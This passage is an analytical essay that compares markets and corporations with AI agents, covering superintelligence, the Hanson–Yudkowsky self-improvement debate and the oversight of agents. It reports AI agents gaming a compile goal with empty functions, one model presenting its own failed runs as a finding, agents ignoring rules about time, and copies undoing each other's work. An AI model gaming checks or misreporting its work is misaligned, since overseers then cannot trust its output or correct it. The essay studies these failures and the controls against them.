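where *G* is the way the system revises its rule. A simple reflex has no memory and always responds in the same way. Other systems have a memory but never revise the rule, such as a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. Only systems that revise the rule can be agents, on this proposal, though revising it is not enough to make them agents.

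To illustrate the condition, Kagan and colleagues simulated three devices and fed them the same repeating signals. A thermostat's response stayed the same, a memristor's followed the same loop every time, and an adaptive memristor's drifted from one cycle to the next. An outsider could run this test without knowing how a device works.

The paper's classification needs more work. It lists on/off thermostats as systems without memory, but lists "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch on and off, as systems with memory. The simulated thermostat switches according to a timetable and ignores its input.

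The condition separates two markets that look alike. The auctioneer in the flour market remembers the last price but always adjusts it by the same rule, so that market fails the condition. A betting market appears to pass, because each result changes how much weight each bettor's opinion carries. The condition is only a necessary one, so passing it does not make a betting market an agent. Failing it is also no reason to deny that the flour market is an optimizer.

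### False positives

Survivorship bias is the most common reason people see skill that isn't there. Suppose 1,024 chief executives each have an even chance of a good year, whatever they do. After five years, about 32 will have had only good years, and people could wrongly credit their methods. About 16 of those 32 will then have a bad sixth year. Checking the survivors' results in later years or in a new setting exposes the mistake.

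A related mistake is to credit the members of a group for the effects of selection. Tenured professors may be good at collecting citations because universities select for it, in which case the optimization process is the university's promotion system. If luck alone decides who survives, there is no optimization process, because the survivors have nothing useful to pass on.

Observers also infer an objective from an outcome they have already seen. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two firms that each try to maximise only their current profit, using ordinary statistical estimates of demand. In the model, the firms cannot make agreements or punish each other. Their prices tend towards the competitive level, but occasionally drift up to what a cartel would charge, stay there for a time, and then fall again. An investigator who examined the market during one of these episodes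 would mistake the firms for a cartel.

*The eureka fallacy of optimization*, an essay on scientific explanation, describes a longer-running example. In any large body of text, a few words are very common and most are rare, in proportions that follow a regular law. In 1949 the linguist George Kingsley Zipf argued that this was because people were minimising effort. Herbert Simon later obtained similar proportions from a random growth process with no purpose. Common words do tend to be short, which saves effort, but that tendency is much too weak to explain such an exact law. Yudkowsky's rule of holding back some evidence to test a guessed objective helps here.

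The last mistake is to treat whatever a system does as its purpose. New York's food supply reliably produces food scraps every day. If the city halved them, nobody would expect the system to restore the old amount, so the scraps are a by-product. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made the same point with the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the curved triangles that appear wherever arches hold up a dome. Artists decorated them so beautifully that a visitor might think the building existed to display them.

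A determined theorist can defend almost any claim about a system's purpose against contrary evidence. The essayist once agreed to mentor a younger academic without thinking of favours or reputation. Someone could still say that the essayist was following a norm that had evolved to keep people's commitments in balance. That explains a momentary decision by years of cultural change, and it is hard to imagine what could refute it. Taken far enough, this reasoning makes everything an optimizer, since any system perfectly achieves the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by judging a system on its effects and excluding its own actions from the goal.

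### Six systems compared

The table applies the tests to six systems. The entries for the bottle cap and thermostat follow from how they work. The pricing program uses Q-learning, and the AI agent is the language model in the grid. "Missing" means there seems to be no published result. The column that compares a goal with a mechanism has the most gaps because the rival descriptions must be written down before anyone can test them, and nobody seems to have done this for markets and firms.

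| System | Returns after a disturbance | Follows a changed objective | Succeeds in a new setting | Goal predicts better than mechanism | Search inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No, it fits one size of bottle | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes, always by the same route | Yes if someone turns the dial, no if the heater becomes a cooler | Yes, in another heated room | About equal | No |
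| Competitive market | Yes in some models, while in others prices cycle | Yes in theory, as prices follow budgets; real markets missing | Mixed in the laboratory, depending on rules and traders | Missing | Yes in a double auction, which selects the best bids; whole economies missing |
| Large firm | Missing | Mixed: supermarket prices fit customers between chains but not between stores | Missing | Missing, though a fixed rule predicted one store's prices very well | Yes, but managers often stop at the first good option |
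| Pricing program | Yes in simulations | Only after retraining | No, high prices collapsed with new rivals | Missing | Barely, it picks the highest of 15 stored estimates |
| Designed AI agent | Partly tested: it fetched a key when a door blocked the way | Yes, apart from some attraction to useless keys | Yes on rotated grids, less well on larger ones | Missing | Partial: a rough map and short plans, with no comparison of routes found |

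## How these processes compare with designed AI agents

The language model that crossed small grids was easy to test, but it is much weaker than the AI agents that companies now use to write software and do research. Some people think we already know how to live with such agents, however capable they become, because we have lived with markets and corporations for centuries.

### The claim that superintelligence already exists

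Writers on AI use *superintelligence* for something that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly every kind of thinking. The strongest form of the argument that we should call corporations and markets misaligned superintelligences is that we would call a computer program one if it had the same properties. Corporations and markets can do things no individual can. A company can design a whole airliner, and markets supply pencils for pennies even though nobody knows how to make every part of one from raw materials. Corporations and markets also push towards results, such as profit, that only partly match what people want. Nobody fully understands them, and governments struggle to control them.

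The argument holds despite evidence that firms often miss easy profits, because it requires only that firms outperform individuals and push in a direction that nobody chose for humanity's sake.

People draw opposite conclusions from comparing corporations to AI. Some find AI less alarming because they see corporations as misaligned superintelligences that humanity has lived with for centuries while growing much richer. Others conclude that corporations are the real danger, and that talk of future AI distracts from the harm they are doing now. Both conclusions assume that corporations resemble advanced AI in the ways that would make AI dangerous.

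### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* combines many lesser minds into a system that far outperforms any existing one. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

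Firms come closest to collective superintelligence, according to AISafety.info, a site that answers common questions about AI risk. A firm can design every part of a smartphone at once or sell coffee in thousands of places. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. Bostrom reserved the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than present human groups, so even the largest firm doesn't meet his definition.

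A group can ask everyone for an idea and use the best one, but the returns diminish quickly. Suppose the quality of each person's idea follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of 10 ideas will average about 115, the best of 1,000 about 132, and the best of a million about 149. The group also has to recognise the best idea. When the Go program AlphaGo played its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol in 2016, expert commentators at first thought it might be a mistake, and a committee of Go players would probably have rejected it.

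### Aircraft, Go and Kasparov

In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky replies that a corporation is superhuman only at work that can be divided into parallel pieces. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because aircraft design divides well. Playing Go doesn't divide this way, so in 2010 a company the size of Microsoft could have done little better than let its strongest player choose the moves, and it would have lost to the world champion.

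Yudkowsky also mentions a chess game that came close to testing this. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played White against "the World", a team that anyone could join on a Microsoft website. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Each side had a day to choose its move, and the World played whichever move got the most votes. Four young players published recommendations, and others posted their analysis on a public forum, which Kasparov could read. On the tenth move the World played a new move suggested by one of the four, 15-year-old Irina Krush, and the position became extremely complicated. Near the end, Krush's advice on one move did not reach the voters in time, and they chose a weaker one. The World resigned after 62 moves and four months.

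The result supports Yudkowsky, but the game was closer than the result suggests. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a single game. Most of the voters would have lost to him quickly on their own, so discussion and expert advice greatly improved the World's play. But even with 50,000 people and a day for each move, the World did not play better than the best individual.

Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. Companies often choose worse strategies than their cleverest employee would, and sometimes worse than their chief executive would. Markets can do better on narrow questions. When a company does something foolish, its share price often falls, so investors have noticed a mistake that the company's own procedures failed to prevent.

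He rejects both popular conclusions, arguing that our survival of corporations tells us little about whether we would survive a system that lacks their weaknesses. Anyone who says corporations are the real danger, he adds, must first show that superintelligent AI would be harmless or is very unlikely. That demand is a little too strong, since someone could accept that both are dangerous and still think governments should deal with corporations first. But the resemblance between corporations and AI can't settle which is worse.

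### Five points of comparison

Yudkowsky compared corporations with an imagined AI that turns everything into paperclips. AI agents now exist, but they match that picture only in some respects.

| | Markets | Firms | AI agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Prices can move in an instant, but production follows slowly | No faster than their staff when steps must happen in order | Often faster than people, and users can pay for more speed |
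| Copying and coordination | Rivals copy what sells, and prices coordinate them with very little detail | Training takes months, and staff coordinate by talking and writing | Exact copies are available at once, but can get in one another's way |
| Unity of purpose | None, since each trader has their own aims | Partial | One assigned task, which agents may misread or abandon |
| Improving their own reasoning | Money moves towards better forecasters | Can change procedures but not brains | Help to build their successors, while people still supply most of the main ideas |
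| People who can refuse | Anyone can refuse a trade, but someone else may accept it | Every employee and director | The few who run the agents, and the companies and governments that control access |

### Speed

The clearest recent case is the translation of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. The programmer Jarred Sumner, who works for Bun's owner, Anthropic, did this using a pre-release version of the company's model Claude Fable 5. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the program had 535,496 lines of code and that the job took 11 days. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

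Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. By that estimate, the agents were about 33 times as fast as the team, but there were about 21 times as many of them. If all 64 ran throughout, each did only about one and a half times as much in a day as an engineer would have, even though the agents worked around the clock. Most of the gain came from the number of agents, so by Bostrom's classification this was closer to a collective superintelligence than to a speed superintelligence.

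Users can run Claude Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times its normal speed for twice the price, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A firm can't pay its engineers to think that much faster. This difference matters most when each step depends on the one before, because hiring more people doesn't help then.

An AI agent's speed is of little use if somebody has to redo its work. The research group Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks from its own staff's jobs, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to answer in, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important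 finding about the models. The agents did better on clearly defined jobs such as coding, and Epoch now partly automates its basic charts.

The abilities of AI agents are very uneven. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, which hardly any human expert could do. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the model "almost" a general intelligence, with gaps that are harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier systems. A firm's abilities are uneven for a different reason, since it can hire an expert wherever it finds a gap.

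### Copies that have to cooperate

A firm that wants 64 engineers who know its code has to find them and wait while they learn it. Sumner discussed the translation with Claude for about three hours, had it write up the results as a guide, and could give that guide to every copy of the model. Agents can also manage other agents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays Anthropic's account of an experiment in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days. Starting from an empty folder, they produced a prototype operating system that runs on a laptop.

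Sumner's copies of an AI disrupted each other's work, although Yudkowsky expected such copies to cooperate perfectly. About two minutes after Sumner set them to work on the whole program, one copy put everyone's unfinished changes aside, another restored them, and a third command discarded recent work. Sumner solved the problem much as a manager would, by forbidding certain commands and dividing the agents among four workspaces. Teams of Claude agents had similar trouble in the sepsis experiments, where no agent took responsibility for the finished program.

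A thousand copies of a model also produce less varied ideas than a thousand people. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a 12-week study in which 936 agents each led a research project and exchanged 9,500 messages. Reviewers who did not know which papers were which rated the agents' work as more rigorous than recent human papers. But 89 per cent of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or way of posing a problem, compared with 20 per cent of the agents' papers. If ideas from the same model tend to be similar, asking more copies will improve the best idea even more slowly than in the bell-curve example.

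### One purpose or many

A corporation's employees all want things besides its profit. In Yudkowsky's example, a company might gain from assassinating a rival's chief executive, but the people who took the legal risk would get little of the benefit. An executive may pass up a profitable plan for fear of prison, or because it would mean working harder. These private interests make firms less effective but also much less dangerous. Traders in a market have no official aim in common.

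Current AI agents can put limited effort into a task, even though they have no salary to protect or family to go home to. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave two agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. They dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and ignored explicit rules about how to use their time. The original papers' authors reviewed the results and rejected both.

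Agents can also pursue the wrong goal. At one stage Sumner asked for every part of Bun to compile, meaning that the computer could turn it into a program it can run. Some copies achieved this by replacing faulty functions with empty ones that compiled but did nothing useful, much as GenProg's broken sorting program passed its tests by returning an empty list. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed a long explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

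Today's AI agents lack both the competing private interests of a firm's managers and the single-mindedness of the imagined paperclip maximiser. The lack of private interests is the more worrying difference. Staff who fear prison may refuse to break the law for their company, and the company can't train that fear out of them. Agents have no such fear to hold them back, and better training may make them persistent.

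### If firms don't explode, why would AI?

Organisations have always been able to improve themselves. They reorganise, buy better tools and hire cleverer people, and some sell the tools they use. None has entered a runaway cycle in which each improvement makes the next one faster. The economist Robin Hanson thinks we should expect the same of AI. The summary of *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023) says that firms are already superintelligences of a sort, and that they improve only slowly.

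Hanson developed the challenge in a 2008 online debate, published as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and continue in secret until it can take over most industries. Few investors would believe such a plan. The nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated a mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, years ahead of everyone else. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argues that this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

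After reading Bostrom's book, Hanson argued the point further on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He accepted that machines would eventually do nearly every mental task better than people, but he doubted that one project, with a tiny share of the world's resources, could out-innovate everyone else combined within weeks. He saw intelligence as a name for having many good mental tools, so there was no single place to improve it. He compared the single-project scenario to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry was coming and imagining one blacksmith forging it.

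Yudkowsky's answer is about how directly an improvement feeds back into whatever produced it. Engelbart's mouse made documents easier to edit but didn't change his engineers' brains. Almost all of a corporation's thinking happens in brains it cannot redesign, while an AI system's thinking happens in software, and it can work on software.

Suppose that each doubling of an AI's research ability halves the time a given piece of research takes, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If every further doubling needs three times as much research as the last, the next one will take 18 months and the one after that 27, so progress slows down. If each needs only one and a half times as much, the next two will take 9 months and then less than 7. An endless series of such doublings would fit into four years, though in reality something such as a shortage of chips would interrupt it. Hanson and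 Yudkowsky disagree, in effect, about which of these cases is closer to the truth. In an ordinary firm the feedback hardly starts, because doubling a soap company's output does not double the speed at which its staff work out how to run it.

In 2022 the evidence favoured Hanson, and Overcoming Bias' *Foom Update* could fairly say that the leading AI systems had done "basically zero" self-improvement. That is no longer true. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. METR found that the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI and none of it to faster growth in computing power for training.

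People still direct the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Infobae notes in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) that part of the rise may reflect which tasks researchers choose to hand over. The researchers who handled the main stage of training for GPT-6 Astra credited people with all its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, some said that they had developed ideas in conversation with an AI agent. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of that method's gains.

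The work that AI cannot yet speed up greatly limits the overall speedup. Employees using Anthropic's strongest internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Even if they were right, overall progress could have sped up by much less. If AI makes half of a job 12 times as fast and leaves the other half alone, the whole job is only 1.8 times as fast. If it speeds up nine-tenths of the job, the whole job is 5.7 times as fast. Engelbart's tools sped up a small part of his team's work, which limited the team's overall gain however good the tools were.

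Hanson's question of whether a single project could gain a large lead remains open. He argued that none would gain much of one if better software helps everyone to write better software. But METR found that Anthropic's acceleration came from models the company had not released, so at least some of the advantage stays inside the company for months. METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress, although Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report.

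The slow progress of organisations is good evidence about systems that think with human brains but weak evidence about others, and AI companies now combine both kinds. A doubling of speed in a company full of human researchers is a far smaller change than one machine overtaking the world in weeks, but it is much more than Engelbart's team or any ordinary firm has achieved by improving its own tools.

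### People who can refuse

Yudkowsky observes that even tobacco companies consist entirely of people who might balk at being turned into paperclips. A firm that plans something monstrous has to find staff who will carry it out and keep quiet. This safeguard is weaker in markets, because when one trader refuses a harmful deal, another often takes it.

One engineer monitored the Bun translation. A human team large enough to finish it in 11 days would have included dozens of people who could object. AI models can refuse too, but refusals by copies of one model are not independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each employee or AI copy has a 5 per cent chance of reporting a crime. The chance that at least one reports it is 96 per cent among 64 employees who decide independently, but still 5 per cent among 64 copies that always decide alike. For real copies with different instructions,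 the chance will be somewhere in between, but the consultancy experiment suggests that objections from a few of them may have little effect.

Agents depend on people outside the team, because they run on computers that somebody owns and governments can cut off access. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that US export controls had made the model that translated Bun to Rust unavailable. It is hard to imagine a government stopping a large corporation's entire workforce from working so quickly. This control is stronger than any that regulators have over firms, but only a few people hold it, and it works only while they can tell that something is wrong and the agents cannot copy themselves elsewhere.

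### Which lessons carry over

Some methods that keep firms honest also work well on AI agents. Accountants insist that the person who makes a payment should not also approve it. Sumner applied the same principle by having at least two copies of Claude check each change. These reviewers saw only the new code, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught serious faults, including some that would have corrupted the computer's memory. A test suite with more than a million checks caught others. Nineteen known faults still got through, so separate reviewers help but don't catch everything, which is also true in company accounts.

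Disclosure is another safeguard that can apply to AI as well as to companies. Publicly traded companies must publish accounts, and OpenAI argues that AI companies should have to track and report how much AI is speeding up their research. METR's investigation was something like an outside audit, with the familiar weakness that the company being examined decided what the public could read.

Punishment is harder to apply to AI agents than to corporations. Fines and prison influence a corporation because its managers care about their own money and freedom. An agent has neither, so the law has to act on the people who build and use it. They will have reason to be careful only if courts can trace the harm to them, which is difficult when the harm comes from many agents owned by different companies.

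Regulators have also relied on firms being slow. A corporation may take months to agree on a plan, and an investigator can read its emails and interview its staff before much has happened. At the pace of the Bun translation, a small group of agents can do a year's work before a regulator has arranged a first meeting. Rivals of similar strength also restrain corporations, because no corporation can ignore the others or the state. That protection would fail if one AI project gained a large enough lead.

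The hardest lesson to transfer to AI agents is when to design controls. In the same 2022 post, Hanson argued that people have usually waited for concrete examples of a new thing before working out how to control it, because the controls depend on the details. Nobody in the year 1000 could have written useful rules for cars. Danzig's advice to supervise AI like a junior official also assumes that we can learn from its mistakes. Both described how people learned to manage markets and firms, where even terrible failures left enough people and institutions to write better rules. The same approach is reasonable for present agents, which make plenty of visible, mostly harmless mistakes, but it offers no protection against a system whose first serious failure is irreversible.
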